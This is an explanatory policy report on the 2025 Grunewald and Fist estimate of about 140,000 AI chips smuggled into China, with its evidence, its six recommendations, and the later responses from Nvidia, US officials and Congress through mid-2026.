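# How US policymakers and Nvidia responded to the 2025 Grunewald and Fist report on AI chip smuggling

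## What the June 2025 report claimed and recommended

Since October 2022, the United States has barred companies from selling China the most powerful chips for training and running artificial intelligence (AI). Some of those chips still reach China, mostly through brokers and shell companies elsewhere in Asia. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, published on 11 June 2025, Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 barred chips into China in 2024. They made six recommendations to the chip industry, the Commerce Department, the intelligence agencies and Congress. US officials, members of Congress and Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, have argued over the same questions ever since.

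### The controls and how smugglers get round them

Export controls forbid sending listed goods to certain countries or buyers, or require a government licence to do so. They still apply after the goods leave the US, so a Malaysian company that buys a controlled American chip and ships it on to China breaks US rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls.

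CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, a think-tank summary, lists Nvidia's A100, H100 and Blackwell chips among those that the rules of October 2022 and October 2023 restrict. Until the second set of rules, Chinese companies could still buy the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the first. Nvidia then sold them the H20, an even weaker chip. In April 2025, the government imposed a licence requirement on the H20 for the "indefinite future", according to a stock-market filing (Nvidia, 2025). The administration reversed this decision within months, but when the paper appeared, China could not freely buy the H20 or the more powerful H100, H200 and Blackwell chips.

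BIS relies on exporters to screen their customers, but the law gives them little reason to do so carefully. A company faces criminal penalties only if it breaks the rules wilfully. BIS can impose civil penalties without proving that the seller knew of the violation, but it reportedly prefers not to. Its own enforcement capacity is also limited. Grunewald and Fist report that it had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia, and an enforcement budget of about $55 million in 2024.

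Grunewald and Fist cite a case reported by the news site The Information, in which a company in eastern China wanted servers with about 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million. A Malaysian broker helped it set up a shell company with a website and an email address. The broker also rented space in a Malaysian data centre so that any Nvidia inspector would find the chips where they were supposed to be. Some weeks later, the chips were shipped to China.

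### Who was behind the report

Erich Grunewald worked at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). Tim Fist was an adjunct senior fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and director of emerging technology policy at the Institute for Progress (IFP). All three are US think tanks. CNAS published their paper in collaboration with IAPS, and Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, funded the project. CNAS takes no institutional positions, so formally the views are the authors' own. However, later support for the paper's proposals from CNAS, IFP or IAPS should not count as independent, because it comes from an author's employer.

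### The evidence

Nobody has counted the smuggled chips. Chip companies lose track of their chips once distributors resell them, and both Chinese law and a US-China agreement reportedly limit what BIS can investigate inside China. Grunewald and Fist therefore base their argument on four kinds of scattered evidence.

Sanctions have failed to stop shipments of US chips before. Nikkei Asia found in customs data that $570 million worth went from China to Russia in 2022, up from $51 million a year earlier. Buyers in China also have a motive to evade export controls. The report estimated that the best barred chip was about seven times as powerful for AI training as the best chip China could legally import, and two to three times as powerful as the best Chinese chip. The research group Epoch AI had hardware information on 22 notable models that developers in China had built on their own by 2025,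 and only two of them had been trained on Chinese chips.

History and motive make smuggling likely, but they don't show how much occurs. To estimate quantities, Grunewald and Fist rely on journalists' reporting and web listings.

In their summary, Grunewald and Fist count six news outlets with independent evidence of large-scale smuggling. In the main text, they name four for China: The Wall Street Journal, The New York Times, The Information and the Financial Times. The other two may be Bloomberg, which reported that nearly 9,000 chips reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company, and Reuters, which reported arrests in Singapore. Besides the $120 million order, the reporters found another worth $103 million, and the Singapore authorities arrested three people over servers worth $390 million. One Chinese start-up founder guessed in 2024 that China held more than 100,000 H100s.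 In the reported cases, smuggled chips typically cost only about 1.3 times the list price and arrived within weeks, as one would expect if supply were fairly plentiful.

Grunewald and Fist searched for listings on Baidu Tieba, a forum that doubles as an informal market, and on the shopping sites JD.com and Taobao. They found 132 offers of controlled chips, of which 57 were for servers, which usually hold eight chips each, and 75 were for single cards. Where sellers gave their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips for those with servers and 400 for those with cards. Multiplying these averages by the number of offers gives 98,400 chips (57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400), which is presumably the source of the paper's figure of "around 100,000" in stock. That figure is weak because only some Baidu Tieba listings gave stock, so the calculation applies a few sellers' claims to all three sites. Some listings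 are probably fake, while the largest deals probably never appear on a public website. The authors call the data patchy and use it mainly to show that a market exists.

### From about 70 sellers to 140,000 chips

The headline estimate comes from a Monte Carlo simulation, a program that repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain quantity from a plausible range and records the resulting totals. The estimate depends mostly on one smuggling route, in which shell companies buy modest numbers of chips from resellers in third countries. Grunewald and Fist give a 95 percent chance that smugglers used this route in 2024. The simulation calculates the number of chips smuggled this way by multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells.

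Grunewald and Fist base their estimate of the number of sellers on the about 70 that The Wall Street Journal found advertising in mid-2024, 25 of whom its reporters could verify. The true number might be half or double that, so they use a range of 38 to 150. They assume each seller sells between 17 and 1,000 chips a month.

A rough sum shows what these ranges imply. Assume that both quantities have skewed distributions, with many small values and a few very large ones. The middle value is then close to the geometric midpoint, the square root of the low end times the high end:

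- sellers: √(38 × 150) ≈ 75.5
- chips per seller per month: √(17 × 1,000) ≈ 130.4
- chips per year: 75.5 × 130.4 × 12 ≈ 118,000

This illustration gives a total close to the authors' result, though their own code may use other distributions. The bottom of their range, 17, equals about 200 chips a year, which is also the average per seller that they draw from the news reports. Using 17 instead of 130.4 lowers the total to about 15,000.

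Grunewald and Fist have reasons for a higher estimate. Reporters found single deals of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, and some sellers who usually handled orders for hundreds of chips a month. The most professional smugglers may never have talked to a reporter. But Grunewald and Fist also concede that journalists are more likely to pick up large orders than small ones, so the typical seller may sell fewer chips than the reported deals suggest. Whether the true figure is closer to 15,000 or 118,000 depends on how many chips were sold by people nobody has interviewed.

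The simulation also includes a bolder route, in which smugglers run real cloud computing companies in South or Southeast Asia as fronts. The authors put a 20 percent chance on smugglers using this route alongside the resellers. They assume one to ten fronts, each ordering 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and passing on 40 to 99 percent. The same midpoint method gives about 63,000 chips a year, which would explain at least part of the gap between 118,000 and 140,000. They assign the remaining 5 percent to the possibility that the whole framework is wrong. The authors say they concentrated on how smuggling could succeed and expect that they understated its difficulties.

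Grunewald and Fist estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of around 140,000. Taking into account Huawei's AI chips and the roughly one million H20s that Nvidia reportedly shipped that year, smuggled chips would make up a median of 10 percent of the computing power for training AI that China acquired in 2024 (range 1 to 40 percent), and 6 percent of the computing power for running it.

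The report's wording is in one place more confident than its model. Grunewald and Fist first write that the evidence "strongly suggests" at least 100,000 smuggled chips, but a few pages later they call a total above 100,000 "more likely than not", which is all the simulation supports. Their earlier estimate is another reason for caution. In CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China*, published in October 2023, they gave even odds that a concerted effort would bring more than 12,500 chips into China in 2024. The newer median is eleven times as high. News reports published in between justify much of the increase, but an estimate that can change this much because of a handful of articles could change again.

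### The six recommendations

Most of the six proposals existed in some form before June 2025, so a later law or rule that resembles one of them was not necessarily influenced by this paper.

Grunewald and Fist asked the industry for stricter due diligence, meaning the checks a seller makes on its buyers. Some chip companies already verified customers' addresses, audited distributors or banned resale by contract. Grunewald and Fist wanted Nvidia and its competitors to go further, to demand the same of every distributor they sell to, and to share their plans confidentially with BIS, which would periodically check that the companies carried them out. Nvidia matters most because it had an estimated 80 to 95 percent of the market and can refuse to supply a partner who will not cooperate. The measure needs no new law, but companies would have to spend money on finding out things that the law lets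 them ignore.

The notification requirement would let BIS know where the chips go. The chips' owner would have to report any change of owner or location involving a foreign party or place, once the total passes 100 items in three months. Each notification would give serial numbers and the name and address of the new owner and of the site, and would be due by the end of the following month. BIS would collect the notifications in a database but would not have to approve anything. The authors think BIS could do this under its existing powers and budget, and they supply draft text modelled on a rule for thermal imaging cameras.

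This was a reduced version of a 2023 CNAS proposal, which combined a registry of exported chips with random inspections. The 2023 paper also calculated how many inspections BIS would need. If *N* chips out of a stock of *S* are missing, the number of random checks that will find at least one with probability *p* is ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *N*/*S*). For 10,000 missing chips out of a million and 90 percent confidence, that is 229 checks, or about 460 a year if BIS wants that assurance every six months. The 2025 version drops the inspections, which leaves BIS dependent on what companies report. The shell company in the Malaysian case could have truthfully reported that the chips had arrived and then not reported that they had left.

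Location verification is meant to close that gap. The authors favour a method from IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*. A trusted server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, the chip replies using a secret key to prove its identity, and the server times the exchange. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a one-way time of *T* milliseconds means the chip is at most 200 × *T* kilometres away.

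For example, a server in Osaka might check on a chip that should be in Tokyo. A signal from a Tokyo data centre can reach Osaka in 4.665 milliseconds, which puts the chip within 933 kilometres of Osaka and, for practical purposes, rules out China. If the buyer has resold the chip to a company in Shanghai, the signal takes 24.24 milliseconds. That raises the limit to 4,848 kilometres, well beyond the distance to China, and the owner would have to explain the result. Adding delay on purpose does not help a smuggler, because it only makes the chip look farther from Osaka.

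A faster link than fibre, by radio or laser, could in principle fool the test. The verifier can guard against that by using the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, but then the distance limit for a chip that really is in Tokyo rises to 1,400 kilometres, which is far enough to reach China. IAPS expects that such false alarms could occur in more than half of cases. Even so, it judges the basic scheme cheap, at under $1 million to set up and run for several years with a few dozen servers at most. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* mentions a successful demonstration on Nvidia's H100. The test doesn't read the owner's data or switch off a chip that fails.

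Grunewald and Fist wanted chip designers to add location verification through a firmware update. BIS could then make regular proof of location a condition for buying chips abroad. Senator Tom Cotton's office had announced the Chip Security Act on 8 May, a month before the report, in *Cotton Introduces Bill to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Chips to America’s Adversaries* (2025), and a House version followed a week later. The Senate bill's location requirement would take effect six months after enactment.

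In their fourth proposal, Grunewald and Fist asked the Director of National Intelligence to make export enforcement a top collection priority, and to form a joint team with the Commerce Department that would map smuggling networks and warn BIS of shipments about to leave. The intelligence agencies have long experience with drug trafficking and nuclear smuggling, but at the time their main channel to BIS was a unit that helps review licence applications. That unit is little use against chip smugglers because they do not apply for licences.

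Grunewald and Fist also proposed a whistleblower programme. Someone whose tip leads to a penalty would receive 10 to 30 percent of it and be protected against retaliation. Foreigners would qualify too, since most violations probably happen abroad. The proposal is modelled on the Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which has paid more than $2.2 billion to 444 people. Two senators had introduced a bill to create a chip-smuggling whistleblower programme on 10 April 2025. Senator Mark Warner's office, in *Warner, Rounds Introduce Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American AI Chips* (2025), describes the same 10 to 30 percent share, paid out of the fines, and a 60-day deadline for opening an investigation into any credible report. Grunewald and Fist also recommended allowing *qui tam* lawsuits, which Warner's summary of the bill does not mention. In these lawsuits, a private person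 sues a violator on the government's behalf and keeps part of the proceeds. The Justice Department could take over the case or leave the person to pursue it alone.

Grunewald and Fist's last recommendation was that Congress raise BIS's budget from $191 million to $313 million for fiscal year 2026, a 64 percent increase that matched the White House's request. In 2023 they had asked for an increase of about $57 million. They argue that the new increase would pay for itself if it led to penalties over 2,100 H100s a year, or about $58,000 a chip, and they cite the $300 million penalty that BIS imposed on the disk-drive maker Seagate in 2023 for sales to Huawei. But Seagate is a large company with a US business to protect, while a shell company in Malaysia can close as soon as it hears from BIS. Grunewald and Fist acknowledge that BIS finds it harder to punish violators abroad.

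## The first response, June to December 2025

Nvidia had denied that smuggling was happening before Grunewald and Fist estimated its scale. In an interview on 17 May 2025, Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Droulers (2025), in *Nvidia CEO sees no evidence of AI chip diversion into China*, gives two reasons for Huang's confidence. The first is that Nvidia's latest systems are too big to smuggle, since a Grace Blackwell system holds up to 72 AI chips and weighs nearly two tons. The second is that the countries and companies that buy from Nvidia want to keep buying, so they "monitor themselves very carefully".

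The first reason applies only to the newest products. Most of the smuggling in the June report involved older chips, which sellers offered as single cards or in servers of eight. Quartz mentions chips labelled as tea or toys and others packed with live lobsters. In any case, two tons is not much for a freight company. The second reason holds for buyers who plan to order again, but a shell company that a broker set up for one shipment has no reputation to protect.

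Huang also had a lot of money at stake. On 28 May, eleven days after the interview, Nvidia announced a $4.5 billion hit to its inventory because of the new rule on H20 exports. Sternlicht (2025) put the lost revenue at $10.5 billion in *Nvidia's CEO blasted Trump policy that will cost the company $10.5 billion*. The same month, Nvidia dismissed smuggling claims by Anthropic, the US company that makes the AI model Claude, as tall tales. According to Fortune, it accused Anthropic of trying to "manipulate regulators". Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers that tighter controls would hold back, so it also had a commercial interest in the dispute.

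### Nvidia's answer to the Financial Times

Nvidia seems not to have replied directly to the June report, but it responded to the press. On 24 July, the Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's chips had entered China illegally in the three months after the Trump administration tightened controls. It based this on sales contracts, company filings and people who knew about the deals. The most popular product was the B200, a Blackwell chip, which Chinese distributors had begun selling in May to companies that supply data centres.

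The Financial Times figure is in dollars, but it can be roughly converted to chips, the unit Grunewald and Fist used. The order in the Malaysian case came to $50,000 a chip. At that price, $1 billion buys 20,000 chips, a rate of 80,000 a year, compared with the June report's median of 140,000 for 2024. B200s probably cost more than H100s, which would mean fewer chips, but the newspaper's figure is also a minimum. The finding therefore fits easily within the report's very wide range but does little to support its median.

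Newsio's *Nvidia addresses AI chip smuggling, says bootleg datacenters are a ‘losing proposition’* (2025) reprints Nvidia's reply from CNBC. The reply did not dispute that the chips were in China, although Huang had said in May that there was no evidence of diversion. "Trying to cobble together datacenters from smuggled products is a losing proposition", a spokesperson said, because data centres need service and support, which Nvidia provides only for authorised products.

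A day later, Reuters reported on the companies in China that repair such chips. In the story, published by BNN Bloomberg as *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), two repair firms in Shenzhen say that around a dozen small companies do this work. One of the two had fixed gaming cards for 15 years before it started repairing AI chips in late 2024. It now handles up to 500 Nvidia chips a month and tests them in a room with 256 servers, according to The Decoder's *Reuters says at least a dozen Shenzhen firms repair banned Nvidia H100*. Some sellers also offer support. Lee and Li, in *Nvidia's flagship chips pour into China via gray channels*, describe vendors who advertise B200s with testing and after-sales service on TikTok and RedNote, a Chinese social network.

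Not all of these repairs are evidence of smuggling. Chinese companies could legally buy the A100 until the autumn of 2022, so a broken A100 may have been bought legally. But the US banned the sale of the H100 to China before Nvidia launched it, and the two Shenzhen firms say they mostly fix H100s.

Nvidia is probably right that a data centre without its support costs more to run and breaks down more often. But smuggled chips are a bad purchase only if the buyer has a better alternative. The buyers in the June report's cases typically paid more than the list price, and they presumably knew that Nvidia would not provide support.

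Nvidia again expressed outright doubt about smuggling in December, when The Information reported that DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, was using banned Nvidia chips. Nvidia said it had seen no substantiation of "phantom data centers" that smugglers built to deceive it, then took apart and rebuilt elsewhere. "While such smuggling seems far-fetched, we pursue any tip we receive", it added, in a statement quoted by Gizmodo. The June report had described much the same trick in the Malaysian case, so Nvidia had no reason to find the idea far-fetched, even if it never received proof it could act on.

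### Sacks, Kessler and the size of the problem

David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, made Huang's argument about the chips' weight on 10 June, the day before the report came out. He told a conference in Washington that people talk about the chips as if they would fit in a briefcase, but they are "server racks that are eight feet tall and weigh two tons". Alper (2025), in *Trump's AI czar downplays risk AI chip exports could be smuggled*, also quotes him as saying that it is "very easy to basically verify that they're where they're supposed to be".

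Sacks was defending a new policy of selling chips more widely, which is easier to justify if they are unlikely to be smuggled. The Biden administration had written a "diffusion rule" that capped how much American AI computing power some countries could import, partly to stop chips from reaching China through them. The Trump administration scrapped it and agreed to large chip projects in the Gulf. Sacks worried more about losing those markets than about smuggling. He said that if Huawei's chips were everywhere in five years, "that means we lost".

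Two days after Sacks spoke, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who runs BIS, appeared at a House subcommittee hearing, *Bureau of Industry and Security Fiscal Year 2026 Budget* (House of Representatives, 2025). He said that America's adversaries were "very good at finding ways around the rules, and that's happening" (Zafar, *China's Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*). Quartz contrasts Huang's denials with Kessler's statements to lawmakers that year about chip smuggling, "It's happening" and "It's a fact". Later in 2025, Kessler told TIME that BIS caught significant smuggling but feared it was "just the tip of the iceberg", a remark that Sen. Tom Cotton's office (2026) quotes in a letter.

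Checking on the chips was harder than Sacks made it sound because BIS had only 12 export control officers abroad to cover the whole world. Kessler asked for 30, along with nearly 200 enforcement agents inside the US and $6 million for engineers and other technical experts. Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) puts the total budget request at $303 million, $10 million less than the figure in the June report. The hearing took place the day after Grunewald and Fist published, but the White House had already asked for the money, so their recommendation did not influence the request.

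The two men agreed on more than these quotes suggest. Kessler praised the Gulf deals at the same hearing, said they would help "cement America's primacy", and promised that BIS would check whether chips would be secure before approving exports. Not everyone at the White House played down the risk, either. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, spoke of "broad and bipartisan concern" about smuggling to China, according to *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*, a page by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill. Officials broadly agreed on selling more American chips around the world but disagreed about how many would end up in China, and so about how much effort to put into preventing that.

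In August, Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly placed tracking devices in some shipments of advanced chips that they thought might be diverted to China (Nusca 2025, *U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments*). The use of trackers suggests that it was not very easy to verify where the chips were.

Witnesses in Congress were already asking for measures close to those in the report. On 25 June, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told the House Select Committee on China that export controls had "very glaring gaps". He pointed to reports of large-scale smuggling and asked Congress to pass the Chip Security Act and a second bill to stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips through foreign cloud services. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wanted more technical staff at the Commerce Department. Thomas Mahnken, who heads a defence think tank, called the controls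 "extremely important" but expected China to improve regardless. Export Compliance Daily's account of the hearing, *Congress Urged to Pass Two Bills to Tighten Chip Export Controls*, doesn't mention the June report, and both bills predate the report.

Others did use the estimate. In July, Quartz reported the full range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips and attributed it to CNAS. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund gives only the median, 140,000, and values the chips at $5–7 billion, or a plausible $36,000 to $50,000 each. Its page doesn't mention that the true number might be a tenth as high. Quartz also writes that more than 70 distributors were openly selling restricted chips "as of this month". This looks like The Wall Street Journal's count from mid-2024, which underlies the estimate itself, so it is probably not new evidence of smuggling in 2025.

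Malaysia, where the broker in the $120 million case worked, began requiring permits for exports of AI chips. Its imports of advanced chips had risen by more than 3,400 percent in early 2025, according to Quartz. A permit requirement is stronger than the notifications Grunewald and Fist proposed, because the exporter has to wait for approval. But the information goes to Malaysia's government, so BIS would have to ask for it.

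### From the H20 to the H200

While officials argued about smuggling, the administration was reconsidering which chips Nvidia could legally sell to China. It had blocked the H20 in April, calling sales of the chip a "loophole", according to CPO Magazine. The H20 has much less computing power than an H100, but its fast memory makes it useful for running trained AI models. In July, after Huang had lobbied Trump in person, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 again. Huang was soon asking for more, saying in Beijing that week that "whatever we're allowed to sell in China will continue to get better and better".

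On 8 December, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a stronger version of the H100. A formal licensing rule followed in January 2026. Also on 8 December, the Justice Department revealed Operation Gatekeeper, a case against a US-based network that had smuggled Nvidia chips to China. The case involved more than $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, according to TechRepublic's *Nvidia Calls DeepSeek Smuggling Claims ‘Far-Fetched’*, so it covered a chip that Trump had just agreed to let Nvidia sell. The Wire China's *Chasing the Chip Smugglers* (2026) notes that the controversy over the H200 overshadowed the case.

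According to Tom's Hardware's *US senators want to suspend Nvidia AI chip export licenses to China*, Huang's main argument for selling was that the US gains if Chinese companies use American technology. If developers in China build on Nvidia's chips, they have less reason to write software for Huawei's, and Huawei has less money to improve its chips. But Epoch AI's data on Chinese models suggest that developers there already preferred Nvidia while the controls were in force. Beijing was also trying to end its dependence on foreign chips, so a few years of H200 sales could help Chinese AI companies while Huawei caught up.

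The administration's second reason was reportedly that Huawei had nearly caught up. Bloomberg reported that White House officials had found that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips. They also expected Huawei to be able to make "a few million" of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026. In June, Kessler had told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025, but warned against taking "too much comfort" from the number.

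John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, disputed both points in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 12 December (House Select Committee on China, 2025). He wrote that Huawei's system matches Nvidia's only by using more than five times as many chips (384 against 72), and that the 910C was largely a foreign product. The research firm TechInsights had found that its critical components came from TSMC in Taiwan and from Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea, and TSMC had made nearly three million chips for a Huawei shell company before the US acted. Without that supply, Huawei would have to make the 910C in China, and its next design, the 910D, was a step backward. If Moolenaar is right, an estimate of a few million chips in 2026 is far too high, and the argument that the US has little left to protect is wrong.

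Legal sales might also reduce smuggling, since few companies would pay a broker for a chip they can order from Nvidia. The Financial Times' finding offers some support, because the three months of heavy smuggling came right after the government cut off the H20. But the buyers wanted B200s, which are far more powerful and were only then becoming available. Legal H200s would compete with smugglers more directly than legal H20s, though customers who wanted the best chips would still have to get Blackwells illegally.

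The larger problem is that legal chips add to China's computing power just as much as smuggled ones, and that added power is why smuggling matters to Grunewald and Fist. Moolenaar feared that the H200 decision would give China "potentially millions of chips". Even one million would be about seven times the report's median estimate of the number smuggled in 2024. Ending smuggling by selling the same chips legally would defeat the purpose of the controls, unless one accepts the argument about dependence.

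Democratic Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim had written to Lutnick on 3 December, when the H200 decision was still a rumour. They argued that, because supply is limited, chips sold to China would come at the expense of American start-ups, universities and national laboratories (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). They also pointed out that the Justice Department had just indicted people for trying to smuggle "the exact same chips" and had warned that China wanted them for military modernisation and designing weapons of mass destruction.

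Neither letter uses the 140,000 estimate. Warren and Kim cite The New York Times, the Financial Times and the indictment as evidence of smuggling, and Moolenaar cites the news about DeepSeek. Moolenaar argues that smuggling shows the controls work, because they are "forcing China into increasingly desperate illicit procurement". Quartz had argued the opposite in July, saying that the black market made the debate about controls "largely academic". The June report's figures fit Moolenaar's reading better. If smuggled chips made up about 10 percent of the training power that China acquired in 2024, the controls let some chips through but still kept most of the best hardware out. Quartz would have a stronger case if the share were 40 percent, the top of the report's range.

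Grunewald wrote in *AI Chip Smuggling is the Default, not the Exception*, published in the AI Policy Bulletin, that the US needs to "strengthen, not weaken, its AI chip export regime", and that the first step is to stop the smuggling.

### Location checks and "backdoors"

The administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, told agencies to explore location verification for AI chips, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, later confirmed that they were doing so, according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. This matches the third recommendation in the June report. But the Chip Security Act had already made the idea prominent in May, and exploring location verification did not commit the administration to requiring it.

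China objected almost at once. On 31 July, about two weeks after the US allowed H20 sales again, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over concerns that the chip could be tracked and turned off remotely. It demanded that Nvidia explain the H20's "backdoor safety risks". A backdoor is a hidden way into a device that bypasses its normal security. Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them" (Fortune, 2025). It repeated the denial in a blog post and through a spokesperson.

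Nvidia was trying to win back Chinese customers while US senators wanted it to add a tracking function to its exports. When news broke that US authorities had secretly put trackers in selected shipments, Nvidia had to issue another denial. "We don't install secret tracking devices in our products", it said in a statement quoted by OODA Loop. The trackers had nothing to do with how the chips were designed, but that might not do much to reassure customers in China.

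China's complaint combined location tracking with a kill switch, but the proposed check would only track a chip, very roughly, by timing its replies. It would have little use on an H20 that Nvidia had sold legally to a Chinese company, because that chip is supposed to be in China.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Chip Security Act, says that companies, not the government, would prove where their chips are, and that the bill does not prescribe a technology. It says that owners of data centres with no internet connection could choose on-site audits instead, and that chips already transmit data about their temperature and power use.

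This addresses the charge of remote control better than the problem of trust. A foreign customer would have to install firmware that the US government had asked for, and trust that it does only what Nvidia says. Outside experts could inspect the code, which would help, but inspection can't rule out Congress asking for more later. A buyer who fears that has a reason to look at Huawei's chips. It is unclear how many buyers would switch, and Nvidia had an interest in making the risk sound large.

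By December, Nvidia was reportedly introducing its own location software. TechRepublic mentions it alongside the company's denial of the DeepSeek story, so the news came out within days of the H200 decision. The software makes it hard to argue that location checks are technically impossible or are always backdoors. Data centre operators might install it to track their equipment, but it is optional, so a broker who plans to send servers to China can leave it off. It would only help against smuggling if Nvidia or BIS made its use a condition of supply.

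## Officials confirm smuggling and Congress acts, January to June 2026

Trump's promise to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China became a formal rule on 15 January 2026. Until then, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had presumed it would deny applications to export the chip. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for the H200, AMD's comparable MI325X and weaker chips. Blackwell chips stayed off limits. Kessler said in a BIS press release that selling H200s "under controlled conditions" would strengthen American technology.

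### The terms for selling H200s

Some of the conditions protect American buyers. Exporters must certify that sales to China won't delay any US order or take factory capacity that US customers need. A company may export to China at most half as many of a given chip as it has shipped to US customers since the chip came out. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to US customers, it could export up to 500,000 to China, more than three times the June 2025 report's median estimate of all chips smuggled in 2024.

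These terms addressed Warren and Kim's complaint that American start-ups and universities would not get enough chips. They did not satisfy the House Select Committee on China, which argued in April that memory and packaging capacity were so scarce that every H200 made for China would reduce the supply for other buyers.

The exporter must also confirm that the chips are not for military use, describe the buyer's physical security, and explain how the buyer screens its own customers. It must list any companies from China or seven other places that will rent the chips remotely.

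This part of the rule comes closest to the due diligence that Grunewald and Fist recommended, but they wanted Nvidia to check its distributors outside China, where smugglers buy. The rule covers only sales that the exporter declares as going to China, so it does not cover chips smuggled through a broker in Malaysia, for example. Much of the information also comes from the Chinese buyer, although BIS says it will routinely confirm what it can.

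Third-party testing doesn't help against smuggling either. Before a shipment leaves the country, an independent US laboratory must examine all of it or a sample to check that the chips are no more powerful than the application says, but the laboratory can't tell where they go next.

Beijing approved H200 purchases by Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance in January, and the Select Committee cites reports that more than 400,000 chips could follow. But none had arrived by April, David Feith told the Senate Banking Committee in *AI and the American Dream* (Feith, 2026). Feith, a former National Security Council official now at the Hudson Institute think tank, thinks some people in Beijing wanted to make Chinese developers use Huawei's chips. Others may have been holding out for Blackwells, or already had better chips through smuggling. Until H200s arrived in quantity, nobody could test the theory that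 legal sales would put smugglers out of business.

### Peters and the Super Micro case

On 23 February, Reuters reported that a senior administration official had confirmed that DeepSeek was using banned Blackwell chips. The official thought the chips were probably in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, but did not confirm the smuggling method that Nvidia had called "far-fetched" in December. The next day, a House subcommittee asked David Peters, who runs enforcement at BIS, whether chip smuggling was occurring. "Simply put, yes, there is chip smuggling, it is going on", he answered, according to the news agency IANS. Kessler, his superior, had said much the same in 2025.

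In his written statement, *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, Peters (2026) argued that the penalties were too low. The maximum fine is twice the value of the illegal sale or about $374,000, whichever is higher. At the hearing he suggested starting at four times the value. His main examples of recent fines were $252 million for Applied Materials and $95 million for Cadence Design Systems, for illegal exports to blacklisted companies. Neither case involved smuggled AI chips. Higher fines would give large American companies like these a reason to check their customers more carefully, which is what Grunewald and Fist wanted. The fines would have much less effect on shell companies abroad, because BIS has to find them before it can fine them. One member of the subcommittee said that BIS had only 11 officers checking on exports overseas, one fewer than when Kessler asked for 30.

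The case that got Congress's attention came three weeks later, on 19 March, when the Justice Department announced charges against Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, and two associates. Super Micro builds servers around Nvidia's chips and is one of Nvidia's largest customers. Prosecutors allege that the three sent $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that passed most of them on to China, and that they deceived the auditors who were supposed to prevent this. According to Feith, the case would be the largest export-control case in US history.

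The front company bought the $2.5 billion worth of servers, but how much of that reached China is less certain. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth of servers there, all in April and May 2025, but also states that most of the rest followed. When Epoch published in late April, courts had not yet ruled on most of the smuggling allegations it had collected, and in June Feith still described the Super Micro charges as allegations.

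If the charges are true, Grunewald and Fist probably underrated large front companies, to which their model gave only a 20 percent chance. Epoch estimates that the Super Micro servers contained about 80,000 chips, more than half of the June report's median for all of 2024. Epoch also lists Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but that Nvidia could find only about 86,000 in Megaspeed's data centres. The other 50,000 may not have gone to China, and much of this evidence concerns 2025 rather than 2024. Still, two companies account for most of the chips in Epoch's list of cases, while the June report's total came mostly from small sellers.

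### Epoch AI's estimate

Epoch estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, so a newer chip counts as more than one. Epoch estimated the total in two ways and blended the results.

One estimate starts where chips leave the legal supply chain. Epoch added up the cases in indictments and news reports, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then reduced this total for allegations that may be false and for chips that may have gone elsewhere, and raised it for smuggling that nobody has detected. A rough version of the sum looks like this, assuming that three quarters of the Super Micro servers and half of the missing Megaspeed chips reached China:

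- Super Micro: 141,000 × 0.75 ≈ 106,000
- Megaspeed: 111,000 × 0.5 ≈ 55,000
- all other cases: about 30,000
- total, if 80 percent of the reporting is accurate: 191,000 × 0.8 ≈ 153,000
- total, if a quarter of smuggling comes to light: 153,000 / 0.25 ≈ 612,000

Epoch's simulation gives a median of 530,000 for this half. The result depends most on the last step, which adjusts for smuggling that goes undetected. The same calculation gives 1.5 million if 10 percent of smuggling is detected and 191,000 if 80 percent is, almost the same range Epoch reports for this method (180,000 to 1.6 million). Epoch's middle value of 25 percent draws on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and nobody knows whether chip smuggling is detected about as often.

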